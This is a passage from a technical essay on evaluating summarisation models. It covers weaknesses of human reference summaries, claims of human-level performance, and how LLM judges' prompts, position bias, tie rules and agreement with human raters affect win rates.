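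Both faults can be explained by the context in which the highlights were written. CNN and Daily Mail editors wrote them for people who had already seen the headline, so they had no need to repeat it, but the dataset leaves the headlines out. The editors could also include facts that were not in the article, which a labeler who had only the article would reasonably take for inventions. Stiennon and colleagues thought these problems had a large effect compared with the quality differences between models.

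Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness with different annotators. They used 100 CNN/DM articles and had three people rate each summary, marking whether it was faithful to the article and scoring its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

| Source of the CNN/DM summaries | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| Pegasus, fine-tuned on references | 97% | 3.93 | 4.38 |
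| BRIO, fine-tuned on references | 94% | 3.94 | 4.40 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, no examples | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 |

Pegasus and BRIO, two older summarisation models, were trained on CNN/DM references but scored higher than those references on all three measures. The references for the BBC articles were even worse, rated faithful only 37% of the time.

One Daily Mail article in the sample is about a pink, ruby-studded Hermès handbag on sale for £140,000. The reference summary begins "Rare tote is so exclusive that it can't even be brought in store". It never gives the price, and it names Hermès only in its last sentence, which is about the brand's celebrity fans. Those lines would have worked well enough below a headline and a photograph of the bag, but they are confusing as a paragraph on their own.

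### Human summaries written for another purpose

Reddit posters had yet another purpose. A poster's TL;DR appears on the same page as the post and often serves mainly to repeat a request for advice, but OpenAI's labelers judged it by how well it would inform someone who could not see the post. Stiennon and colleagues tried to account for the poster's aims. Their instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance. Serving the same purpose as the original post was fourth, and matching its style was last.

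For news, labelers were told to give less weight to the flow between sentences, because the references were originally bullet points, and to care less about whether a summary matched the article's intent. The references lost to lead-3 even with that allowance.

The TL;DR references are decent by the standards of their source. Filtering removed the shortest ones, and the reward model scored the discarded summaries more than half a point lower on average, a gap that corresponds to a predicted chance of about 62% that labelers would prefer the retained summary. But when labelers rated summaries one at a time, they gave a perfect 7 for overall quality to only 23% of the references, compared with 20% of the 6.7B supervised model's summaries and 45% of the preference-trained model's. These ratings support the claim that the preference-trained model wrote better standalone summaries than the posters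 did, but they are poor evidence of how well the posters could have summarised their own stories for a stranger, because nobody had asked them to.

The same problem affects summaries of scientific papers. *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?*, a 2024 paper, used human summaries taken from reviews of the papers. Evaluators read a paper's abstract and chose the best of three summaries, one by a person and two by language models. The models' summaries won 83% of the votes, but random voting would have given them 67%, because they were two of the three candidates. The test covered only 30 samples, and the researchers caution that they are not claiming the models' summaries are superior.

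### DPO and PPO on the news

Rafailov and colleagues also tested their Reddit-trained policies on CNN/DM, with GPT-4 as the judge. At temperature 0, DPO's win rate fell to 36% and PPO's to 26%. At temperature 0.25, the rates were 31% and 23%. The drop has at least three possible reasons, and the comparison with the Reddit results is complicated by a change of references.

The policies may be worse at summarising news. They learned from posts mostly about relationships, and news articles have a different structure and different kinds of important detail.

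Length may also have hurt them. Like OpenAI's Reddit-trained policy, they probably wrote much shorter news summaries than a model trained on CNN/DM would. Concision was a criterion in the judging prompt, which would have helped them, but a very short summary can still lose for leaving out too much. OpenAI's labeler scores at different lengths suggested that its policy would have done better with longer news summaries.

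The third possibility is that the news references, which are longer and written by professional editors, are harder to beat than the Reddit ones. This is less plausible as a full explanation because labelers rated these references poorly against lead-3, but GPT-4 may rate them higher than the labelers did.

The odds of winning help a little to separate these causes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both policies' odds would have shrunk by the same factor if only the difficulty of the references had changed. DPO's odds shrank by a factor of 2.8 and PPO's by 3.8. Unless the difference is sampling noise, the move to news hurt PPO's summaries more than DPO's, regardless of any change in the references. The Bradley-Terry model also implies that DPO would beat PPO in about 62% of direct comparisons on news, up from 54% on Reddit. The experiment therefore gives some support to Rafailov and colleagues'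 claim that DPO performs at least as well as PPO on unfamiliar text.

This result is much weaker evidence about how good either policy is at summarising news. It would help to have GPT-4 compare lead-3 with the same references. If lead-3 also won only about a third of the time, DPO's 36% would look respectable. If it won two thirds of the time, DPO's summaries would look worse than copying the first three sentences of each article. Comparing summaries of matched length would help to isolate the effect of brevity.

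### Two claims of human-level summaries

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, reported "roughly human-level summarization ability" for a version of GPT-3 trained on only 100 pieces of written feedback. For each Reddit post, a person wrote what was wrong with a model's summary, and a language model used the criticism to write improved versions. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the version for each post that best matched the feedback. The resulting model won 51% of comparisons with human summaries, with a standard error of 5 points.

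The human references were again Reddit users' summaries of their own posts. One user wrote only that she had once asked her boyfriend about meeting another girl and suspected him of lying, and then asked whether to raise it with him. Her summary left out a good deal, including that they were both drunk when she asked and that he had lied to her before. One of the paper's authors did all the judging for this result, on a test set of 100 posts. "Human-level" here means that this one person liked the model's summaries about as much as the posters' own.

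The team replaced this baseline in its next paper, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023). It hired experienced annotators to write an ideal summary of each post in at most 48 tokens. The Reddit users' own summaries of the same posts had the same length limit, but the annotators' summaries beat them 72% of the time in a human evaluation, so the two sets of human references set quite different standards.

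Models trained only on feedback-based rewrites beat the commissioned summaries 31% of the time, and models fine-tuned on the commissioned summaries beat them 29% of the time. The best system added best-of-64 sampling to the feedback-based training and beat them 50.8% of the time.

The two papers report almost identical headline figures, but the second result is a much greater achievement. If the odds multiply, a system that ties with the commissioned summaries should beat the Reddit users' summaries about 72% of the time. The 2022 model, which tied with the Reddit users, should beat the commissioned summaries only about 29% of the time. These conversions are rough because the papers used different evaluators and may have treated ties differently. They still show that a claim of human-level performance can depend heavily on whether the human writers were paid and knew what the summary was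 for.

### Do readers prefer machine summaries?

In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) compared summaries by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human references and with summaries by older fine-tuned models. The five tasks were summarising single news stories, groups of news stories, dialogue and computer code, and writing summaries in a second language. Each task had 50 texts chosen to postdate the models' training data, and two graduate students compared every pair of summaries. The language models' summaries beat the human ones on all five tasks. They argue that most conventional summarisation research is therefore no longer necessary.

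Other annotators counted sentences with hallucinations, meaning claims that contradict the source or do not appear in it. For groups of news stories, the human references had 62 such sentences and GPT-4's summaries had 5. For code, the counts were 46 and 9. The gaps were smaller in the other tasks, and in cross-lingual summarisation GPT-4's summaries had one more such sentence than the references.

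The human references in this comparison have familiar weaknesses. Pu and colleagues collected new news stories from the same sites and in the same way as CNN/DM, which would have reproduced the highlights problem. For the cross-lingual task, the "human" summaries were English references that Google Translate had put into Chinese and a graduate student had corrected. In the worst two sets of references, most hallucinations were additions from outside the source (73% for groups of news stories and 89% for code), some of which may have been true. The study is good evidence that GPT-4 could beat the datasets' references, but it did not test what a careful writer could do with the same instructions.

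Zhang and colleagues hired freelance writers to summarise 100 news articles from CNN/DM and the BBC dataset. Other people then compared their summaries with those of the best model, an instruction-tuned GPT-3. Overall, the two did about equally well, but each judge had a stable preference for one or the other, so the even result depended partly on who was on the panel.

Some researchers responded to poor references by having language models write new ones. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) scored small models by how similar their summaries were to such references. Using a machine-written baseline in a win rate would avoid the problems of missing headlines and stray facts, but the win rate would no longer compare the model with human writing, and an LLM judge may favour machine-written text.

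*Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, from June 2026, is a direct reply to the claim that people have fallen behind. It tests GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi-K2.5 on a much more demanding mix of sources:

- Chinese web novels, with editors' synopses as references
- scientific papers, with news articles for general readers
- several news articles about one event, with a combined summary
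- recorded academic talks, with the papers' abstracts
- European Union laws in 24 languages, with official summaries

Three crowd workers assessed each of 1,820 samples. They saw the source and six unlabelled summaries, one written by a human and five by models. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked them. The human summaries beat each model in 66% to 90% of comparisons across the datasets. When the five models acted as judges, with none judging its own summaries, the human summaries' win rates were 70% to 95%.

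The human summaries' lead came from their content. People scored them 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but found GPT's and Claude's summaries more coherent. Better prompting narrowed the lead only slightly. On a smaller set of 120 samples, human summaries won 71% of comparisons on informativeness, and 66% when the models had to list the most important claims before writing.

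The references are a more likely cause of the reversal than the models, because the models in the 2026 study are far stronger than GPT-4 was in 2023. An official summary of a law is a serious attempt to inform people who will not read the law, while a website's highlights usually are not. The sources in 2026 were also often much longer. LLM judges rated the human summaries 0.18 points higher than the models' on informativeness for the shortest third of the scientific papers, and 0.54 points higher for the longest third.

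Differences in judging may also have contributed. The 2026 workers scored content separately before giving an overall ranking, which could have led them to give it more weight than Pu and colleagues' students did. Of the 787 people who tried to qualify as workers, only the 167 whose scores correlated well enough with those of academic experts were accepted. Such screening removes careless workers, but it may also remove people who like different summaries. *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023) reports average agreement of only 0.044 between expert annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when they compared summaries of similar quality, and argues that stricter instructions might raise agreement only artificially, by hiding real differences in taste. The 2026 study's agreement scores were all at least 0.70.

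The strongest evidence in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* comes from a smaller test in which the human and model summaries had the same purpose. The researchers paid 81 people to write 120 new summaries with the same instructions as the models, up to two hours for each source and no AI tools. The human lead on informativeness and faithfulness was larger than with the published references on all five datasets. On the scientific papers, for example, the lead on informativeness rose from 0.34 to 0.43 points. With 24 summaries per dataset, the exact sizes are uncertain, but the human lead clearly did not depend on unusually good published references.

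The study also examined the extra facts that had counted against human writers in earlier work. With access only to the source paper, its automated fact-checkers found support for 69% of the claims in the human science summaries, against an average of 74% for the models. With web search added, the human score rose because much of the extra background was true. On the other four datasets, the human summaries scored higher than the models' even with the source alone.

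None of the five datasets contains social-media posts, and none of the models had been trained specifically to summarise the material. The 2026 result therefore does not contradict the 79% and 80% win rates that Lee and colleagues' policies achieved on Reddit. A post of at most 512 tokens gives a careful writer less room to outdo a model by choosing and connecting information, and the human summaries in those comparisons were written by the posters themselves.

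## How an LLM judge is asked, and how order affects its answer

An LLM judge reads a prompt containing the post, the two summaries and a question, and a program turns its answer into a win or a loss. Researchers decide how to word the question, what form the answer takes and which summary comes first. Any of these decisions can change the win rate by several points, even if the summaries stay the same.

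### One judgment from start to finish

Rafailov and colleagues print a test post by a 22-year-old man who is about to propose to his girlfriend of almost two years. He has bought the ring and knows she will say yes, but he can't sleep and wants advice on how to relax. The DPO summary mentions the proposal, the anxiety and the lost sleep, and ends with "How can I relax?" The PPO summary makes mostly the same points at greater length and ends with a wish to sleep "tonight (and the night before)", which makes little sense.

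A program randomly labels one summary A and the other B. It then fills in a template that contains, in order, the question, the post, Summary A, Summary B and instructions for the answer. GPT-4 must write one sentence comparing the summaries and explaining its preference, then only "A" or "B" on a new line.

In this case the DPO summary was A, and GPT-4 chose it for conveying the man's anxiety and his goal concisely. The program reads the letter, looks up which model wrote that summary and records a win for DPO. In another printed example, about a 17-year-old who wants to make amends to their parents, the DPO summary was B, and GPT-4 chose it again.

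The sentence comes before the letter so that GPT-4's comparison is already part of its input when it picks a letter. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text so far. If the letter came first, the model would be explaining a choice it had already made. Researchers can also read the sentence when a verdict looks odd, though it isn't guaranteed to give the real reason for the choice.

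### Precise, concise, or complete?

Rafailov and colleagues tried two prompts. In the simple prompt, they asked GPT-4 which summary does a better job of summarising the most important points in the post. The concise prompt adds "without including unimportant or irrelevant details" and the sentence "A good summary is both precise and concise." They added these words because GPT-4, given the simple prompt, preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

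The change of wording reversed the paper's main comparison. DPO beat PPO 47% of the time under the simple prompt and 54% under the concise one, so PPO would have come out ahead if only the simple prompt had been used. The supervised model's win rate against the same PPO summaries rose from 27% to 32%, while the rate for PPO at temperature 1 barely changed. On 150 pairs, DPO's seven-point gain is a net change of about ten verdicts. Some of those may have changed because of the order of the summaries, since the program draws a new random order for every evaluation. The team used the concise prompt for its main results because it gave win rates that were generally closer to those from people.

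Huang and colleagues adapted the concise prompt for their open reproduction of the 2020 pipeline. They kept the words about irrelevant details but replaced the sentence on concision with an instruction to judge by "accuracy, coverage, and coherence". Longer summaries can cover more, so this wording probably favours length more than the DPO wording does. Because both the prompt and the judge were different, comparing their figure of nearly 80% with DPO's 61% is not very informative.

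Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) moved the wording in the opposite direction in *Balancing the Budget*, a paper on how to divide a fixed data budget between imitation and preference training. They tell the judge, GPT-4o, that a good summary of a post should be no more than two or three sentences long. They also include a worked example in which a 26-word summary labelled A beats a 45-word summary labelled B for being more concise. The example makes the instruction concrete, but it also means that the only correct answer the judge has seen is A.

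### Answers other than a single letter

Lee and colleagues needed preference labels for training, and took them from the probabilities that PaLM 2 gave to its possible answers instead of from the answer itself. Their prompt labels the summaries 1 and 2. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the log-probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token, the preference for the first summary is

$$P(1)=\frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}}.$$

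If a model gives "1" a probability of 0.48 and "2" a probability of 0.32, with the rest spread over other tokens, the two probabilities rescale to 0.6 for the first summary and 0.4 for the second. A win rate computed from such numbers would count this as 0.6 of a win for the first summary. It would keep some of the information about close calls that is lost when only the chosen answer is counted.

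However, the probabilities do not necessarily match how a group of people would split. Lee and colleagues also had the model write an explanation, then included it in a second prompt and read the probabilities from there. If the explanation favours the first summary, the probability of "1" is likely to be near 100%, which hides much of the model's uncertainty.

Another option is to let the judge declare a tie. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this with five models on 400 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark that comes with human preference labels. The human labels included 97 ties. Claude Sonnet 4 declared 98, though not always on the same pairs, since it agreed with the human labels less often than any other judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro declared only 12. When Soumik asked for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, Claude's ties fell to 14. The number of ties a judge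 declares therefore depends partly on the prompt, and it affects the win rate unless researchers count a tie as half a win.

A judge can also score one summary at a time. Lee and colleagues asked PaLM 2 for a score from 1 to 10, with 1 for an awful summary and 10 for a perfect one, and averaged the possible scores by their probabilities:

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x).$$

If the model gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the score is 7.4. The same method could produce a win rate by checking which of two summaries scores higher. The judge scores each summary separately, so order can't matter, but it may give nearly the same score to summaries that it could easily tell apart side by side.

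In ranking, the judge sees more than two summaries at once and puts them in order, as Lee and colleagues' human evaluators did. Ranking three summaries gives three pairwise results and ranking four gives six. The results for a single post can't be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. But ranking makes the problem of presentation order harder for an LLM judge, because two summaries can be shown in two orders, three in six and four in 24.

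### Measuring position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to choose a summary because of the order in which the summaries are shown. Huang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Soumik all cite an early paper on it, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* by Wang and colleagues (2023).

The usual test for order effects is to show the judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. A judge that goes by content picks the same summary both times, so picking the same slot both times is inconsistent. An occasional inconsistency may be random, so it also matters which slot the judge favours. A judge choosing at random would pick the same slot twice on about half of the pairs, but it would favour the first slot as often as the second.

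In the other test, the judge compares two copies of the same text, so any preference must come from position or chance. This is cleaner, but the task is unusual, and a capable model can detect that the texts are identical and return a tie if the prompt allows one.

Lee and colleagues ran the swap test on summaries. They took comparisons from OpenAI's TL;DR data in which the human labelers had been highly confident of their choice, which left between 3,000 and 4,000 pairs. Three sizes of PaLM 2 judged them with detailed instructions and a written explanation before each verdict. The team reports how often each model picked the same slot twice, and how those cases divided between the first slot and the second, which gives these shares of all pairs:

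| Judge | Same summary both times | First slot both times | Second slot both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 79% | 2% | 19% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 44% | 1% | 55% |

The reversals are far too one-sided to be random. Lee and colleagues conclude that position bias is worse in smaller models, perhaps because larger ones are better at judging the content. But nearly all of the reduction in bias comes between Extra-Small and Small. Small and Large were about equally biased, in opposite directions, so nobody can safely assume which position a new judge will favour, even within one family of models.

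These rates may understate the effect of order in the comparisons that matter most in method papers. People were confident about these pairs, so many of them probably had a clear winner. Two well-trained summarisers often produce summaries that are hard to rank, and order may then affect the judge's answer more.

### What the remedies do to the win rate

The arithmetic is easiest with a simplified judge. It picks the first slot regardless of content in 30% of cases, and in the other 70% it judges correctly. The policy deserves a win rate of 70%. If the policy's summary always comes first, it wins 70% of the properly judged cases and all of the others:

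$$0.7\times0.7+0.3\times1=0.79.$$

If the model's summary always comes second, the model wins none of the other comparisons, and its win rate is 49%. The same summaries can therefore look much better than the baseline or slightly worse.

With random order, the policy wins half of the cases that position decides. If $q$ is the share of such cases and $W$ the true win rate, the expected result is

$$(1-q)\,W+\frac{q}{2}=0.7\times0.7+0.15=0.64.$$

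Huang and colleagues say they randomise the order to remove positional bias. Random order stops the bias from favouring either side on average, but it also pulls every win rate toward 50%. Here the policy's lead over 50% shrinks from 20 points to 14.

The remaining remedies involve showing the judge the summaries in both orders. Lee and colleagues average the two results. Soumik keeps a verdict only if it is the same in both orders, and otherwise records a tie.

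| Handling of order | Reported win rate |
|---|---|
| Policy always first | 79% |
| Policy always second | 49% |
| Random order | 64% on average |
| Both orders, averaged | 64% |
| Reversal is a tie, worth half a win | 64% |
| Reversal is a tie, dropped from the count | 70% |
| Reversal is a tie, counted as no win | 49% |

Averaging the one-letter verdicts from both orders still leaves the win rate shrunk toward 50%, because a pair decided by position adds one win and one loss. Averaging the judge's probabilities can do better. If the judge gives a summary a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and a 30% chance when it comes second, the two letters cancel out. The average probability is 60%, which still favours that summary.

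Dropping the reversed pairs recovers the true 70% in this example only because the policy should win those pairs as often as the others. In practice, the judge may choose by position mainly when two summaries are about equally good. If so, a fair judge would also split those pairs evenly, and random order would not distort the win rate. The policy would then have to win 79% of the remaining pairs to reach 70% overall, so dropping the reversed pairs would give 79%. Researchers can't tell which of these corrections is right without knowing which pairs a judge reverses.

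Shrinkage also makes small differences harder to detect. In the simplified case, win rates against the references of 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO would be measured, on average, as 57.7% and 54.9%, which narrows the gap from 4 points to 2.8. With separate samples, the gap would then reach 1.96 standard errors at about 2,410 posts per system, up from about 1,160.

Showing both orders takes two calls to the judge for every post. With the same number of calls, judging twice as many posts once each, in random order, gives a more precise win rate. In the 70% example, 1,000 calls give a standard error of about 1.5 points with 1,000 posts judged once, and about 1.8 points with 500 posts judged in both orders. However, the second design also shows how often the judge's choice changes with the order. A compromise that adds few calls would be to use random order throughout and test both orders on a subset.

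Random order can also come out uneven in small samples. With 50 posts, there is about a one in five chance that the policy's summary comes first at least 30 times or at most 20 times. If it came first 30 times, its expected win rate in the example would be 3 points higher than with an even split. Researchers can avoid this without extra comparisons by putting the policy's summary first on exactly half of the posts.

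### Newer judges

Soumik's study, published in April 2026, reports that position bias is now negligible. Soumik tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B between April and June 2025, so all five are well behind current models. Each judge saw 50 pairs of identical answers to questions about mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions, and could answer "A", "B" or "tie". Soumik measured bias as the share of verdicts for the first slot minus the share for the second. This was 0.04 or less for every judge, a net difference of at most two pairs.

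That is good evidence that these models don't pick the first answer blindly, but it doesn't test what happens when two answers differ and the judge has to decide whether the difference matters. The same study's 400 MT-Bench pairs are more informative here because the judges saw each pair in both orders. When Soumik counted disagreements between the two orders as ties, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ties rose from 12 to 54 and GPT-4o's from 14 to 83, so about a tenth of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts and a sixth of GPT-4o's became ties.

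Soumik explains the contrast by distinguishing position bias, a steady lean toward one slot, from position sensitivity, a tendency to change the verdict when the order changes. The verdict counts suggest that some of the sensitivity was position bias. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts that became ties, 34 had favoured the answer shown first and 8 the answer shown second; for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the counts were 28 and 6. The other three judges also lost more verdicts for the first answer, but by margins that could be chance. Soumik also cites *JudgeSense* (2026), which reports that eight of nine judges ended up always answering "A" on pairwise tasks.

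Neither of Soumik's tests used summaries, so they can't show whether newer judges do better than PaLM 2 on TL;DR. But they show that a score near zero on identical texts isn't enough reason to skip swapping the order.

#### When a reversal should be a tie

Soumik also tested whether treating reversals as ties brings the judges closer to the human labels. On MT-Bench, agreement rose for all five judges, by 0.7 to 4.7 points, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing, agreement fell for all five, including by 1.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.1 points for GPT-4o.

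How ties are scored explains much of the difference. About a quarter of the MT-Bench labels are ties, so a judge that declares a tie is often right. In LLMBar, one answer in each pair is always better, and Soumik scored every tie there as an error. For summaries, the rule makes most sense when many pairs are about equal, as they may be when two versions of the same model are compared.

Soumik got the best result on MT-Bench by asking the judge to reason step by step and score five criteria, showing it each pair in both orders, and counting conflicting verdicts as a tie. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with the human labels rose from 63.5% to 71%, at a cost of about a tenth of a cent per comparison, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 58% to 69.5%. Claude tied 12.5% of pairs, compared with 33% when Soumik only swapped the order. Soumik credits the fuller prompt with making verdicts more consistent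 across the two orders. A simpler explanation for Claude is that step-by-step reasoning reduces ties, since asking for it had already cut them from 98 to 14 in a single order.

Swapping the order of two answers can't remove a judge's preference for a feature of the text itself, such as its formatting. The largest bias in Soumik's study was for answers formatted in markdown, with headings and lists, over the same content in plain prose. On the same scale from −1 to 1, this bias ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and treating reversals as ties changed it by no more than 0.06. It seldom arises with TL;DR summaries, which are a sentence or two of plain text. It could matter more for news, where one system may write bullet points and another a paragraph.

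### What papers report

Recent method papers differ in most of these choices. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a variant of DPO that gives more weight to tokens whose meaning the preferred and rejected summaries share. It uses GPT-4o on TL;DR, as Raghavendra and colleagues do, but the two papers' win rates measure different things.

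| Paper | Judge | Posts | Baseline | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4, March 2023 version | Number not reported | Reference summaries | Random for every verdict |
| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Validation set | Reference summaries | Random |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, February 2025 | GPT-4o, no dated version | 500 | Reference summaries | Not stated |
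| Li and colleagues, May 2025 | GPT-4o | 256 | Base model | Randomly swapped in a separate human test |

The two papers use different baselines, so their win rates can't be compared directly. Li and colleagues also count any summary above a length limit as a loss, which affects any comparison with other papers' figures.

The missing version is a less obvious problem, because the provider can point the name "GPT-4o" to a newer model at any time. Soumik, who also used GPT-4o without fixing the version, acknowledges that this limits the reproducibility of the results. A dated version at least identifies the judge. Rafailov and colleagues give one, and so does *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026).

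Leaving out the order can matter more than either. Raghavendra and colleagues' template puts the output of "model_1" in slot A and the output of "model_2" in slot B, but they do not say whether the trained model was always "model_1". If it was, a judge with the 30% bias of the earlier example would give it a win rate of 79%, compared with 64% in random order. The bias would shift all of the paper's summarisation win rates in the same direction. The paper's comparison of ways to divide the data budget would mostly still hold, because every trained model would have been in the same slot and judged against the same references. But the bias could distort a comparison between one of these win rates and another paper's.

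## How far LLM judges agree with people

An LLM judge can match people's choices in individual comparisons or their overall win rate for a system, but neither kind of match guarantees the other. Suppose that on every post, 60% of people prefer the policy's summary to the baseline's, so the human win rate is 60%. A judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, which is the highest agreement possible, but it gives the policy a win rate of 100%. A judge that ignores the summaries and randomly picks the policy's 60% of the time matches the human win rate, but agrees with people on only 52% of comparisons ($0.6^2+0.4^2$).

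The usual check on a judge is raw agreement, the percentage of comparisons on which two judges choose the same summary. People sometimes disagree with each other, so an LLM judge's agreement with people means little unless it is compared with how often two people agree.

### How often two people agree

To get consistent labels, Stiennon and colleagues paid new labelers to train on summaries that the researchers had already compared, sometimes with immediate feedback on the researchers' choice and the reasons for it. The team kept labelers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. On pairs of summaries from the 1.3B supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points respectively, so the difference could be due to chance. Both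 figures exclude comparisons in which either person had no preference.

The team also measured how often two labelers agreed when both summaries came from the same model.

| Source of both summaries | Two labelers agree | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 68.6% | 1.7 points |
| 6.7B supervised model | 70.8% | 2.6 points |
| 6.7B preference-trained model | 60.4% | 5.9 points |
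| 6.7B model fine-tuned on CNN/DM | 66.9% | 4.3 points |

Random choices would agree 50% of the time. The drop to 60.4% for the preference-trained model is only about 1.6 standard errors, but it fits a wider pattern of lower agreement on harder pairs. Agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest pairs were two high-temperature summaries from one preference-trained policy, while the easiest compared a high-temperature summary from a supervised model with the reference.

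The Bradley-Terry model explains why agreement falls as summaries get closer in quality. If a person picks the better summary with probability $p$, two people agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, because they can both pick the better one or both pick the worse one.

| Difference in reward | A person picks the better summary | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 91% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
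| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

Two summaries from one well-trained policy are often about equally good, so agreement on them can fall to 60% without anyone becoming careless.

Labelers also sometimes disagree about what matters in a summary. In one post, a woman planning her wedding worries that she will cry while trying on dresses, because her mother left when she was 14, and that this will offend her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covers both problems but adds that she doubts whether to try on dresses at all, which she never says. The other is accurate but mentions only the crying and the mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. An LLM judge will therefore disagree with at least three of the seven, whichever summary it picks.

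Discussion and voting reduce disagreement between people. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. On the training data, a single labeler agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labelers did so 77% of the time. A judge's measured agreement will therefore usually be lower with individuals than with a majority.

### The DPO human study

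Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 for their main results and checked its judgments against those of 25 volunteers. The volunteers were Stanford students (undergraduate through PhD), recent graduates or visitors, mostly in computer science. Each compared 25 pairs of summaries, but one volunteer finished too late to be counted, which left 600 judgments.

The team compared PPO at temperature 0, its best setting, with three models picked to cover a range of quality: DPO at temperature 0.25, the supervised model at 0.25 and PPO at temperature 1. Two people judged each of the 100 pairs with PPO at temperature 1 and most of the 150 pairs with DPO. One person judged each of the 125 pairs with the supervised model. Excluding the few ties, there were 593 judgments.

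| | DPO | Supervised model | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4 (simple) agrees with a person | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4 (concise) agrees with a person | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Two people agree | 65% | not measured | 87% |

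Rafailov and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is a reasonable proxy for human judges, because it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. The figures for DPO and for PPO at temperature 1 support this, although the human agreement rates have standard errors of 3 to 4 points. There is no such comparison for the supervised model.

The volunteers answered the question in the simple prompt, which did not ask them to reward concision. Even so, GPT-4's win rates were closer to theirs with the concise prompt, differing by an average of 7 points, compared with 10 for the simple prompt.

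Agreement on individual comparisons did not improve, averaging about 77% over all the judgments with the simple prompt and 76% with the concise one. The new wording mostly changed the direction of GPT-4's errors, so that more of them cancelled out. Testing the concise prompt on the same judgments that the team used to choose it also slightly favours that prompt, so a new set of human labels would be a fairer test.

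Agreeing with people as often as they agree with each other is also a modest standard. If two people agree 65% of the time, a judge that always makes the majority's choice can agree with individuals 65% to 77% of the time. The figure is 77% if every pair of summaries splits people in the same proportion, and 65% if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. OpenAI's 6.7B reward model would have met this standard in 2020. It agreed with labelers 71%, 70% and 62% of the time on the three TL;DR sets above, close to the rates for two labelers. Yet training policies too hard against a similar reward model still led to overoptimisation.

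### Which system the disagreements favour

Raw agreement gives no direction, but together with the two win rates it is enough to work one out. Let $b$ be the share of comparisons on which the person chose the tested model and GPT-4 chose its opponent, and $c$ the share on which it was the other way round. Then

$$b+c = 1-\text{agreement},\qquad b-c=\text{human win rate}-\text{GPT-4 win rate}.$$

With the concise prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people much less often about DPO than about the supervised model, but its win rate for DPO was more accurate. It disagreed with people on 21% of the supervised model's comparisons. About 16 points of that disagreement went against the model and 5 in its favour, so GPT-4's win rate was 11 points too low. For DPO, it disagreed with people on 33% of comparisons, but the disagreements split 18.5 to 14.5 and mostly cancelled, so the win rate was off by only 4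 points.

This treats the person's choice as correct and assumes that both win rates cover the same judgments. The 11-point error is about 2.7 standard errors, while the errors for DPO and for PPO at temperature 1 are under 2, so each of those two could be due to chance. But GPT-4 chose PPO at temperature 0 more often than people did in all three matchups and under both prompts, perhaps partly because it tends to prefer longer text.

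Raw agreement can also be high simply because a matchup is one-sided. People rejected the temperature 1 summaries 83% of the time, so a judge that always picked the other side, without reading anything, would agree with them 83% of the time. GPT-4 managed 85%. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with $p_e$, the agreement expected if each judge kept its own win rate but chose independently of the other:

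$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=hg+(1-h)(1-g).$$

Here $h$ is the human win rate and $g$ is GPT-4's. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For PPO at temperature 1 with the concise prompt, $p_e$ is $0.17\times0.12+0.83\times0.88$, or 0.751. Kappa is then $(0.85-0.751)/(1-0.751)$, or about 0.40.

| | DPO | Supervised model | PPO, temperature 1 |
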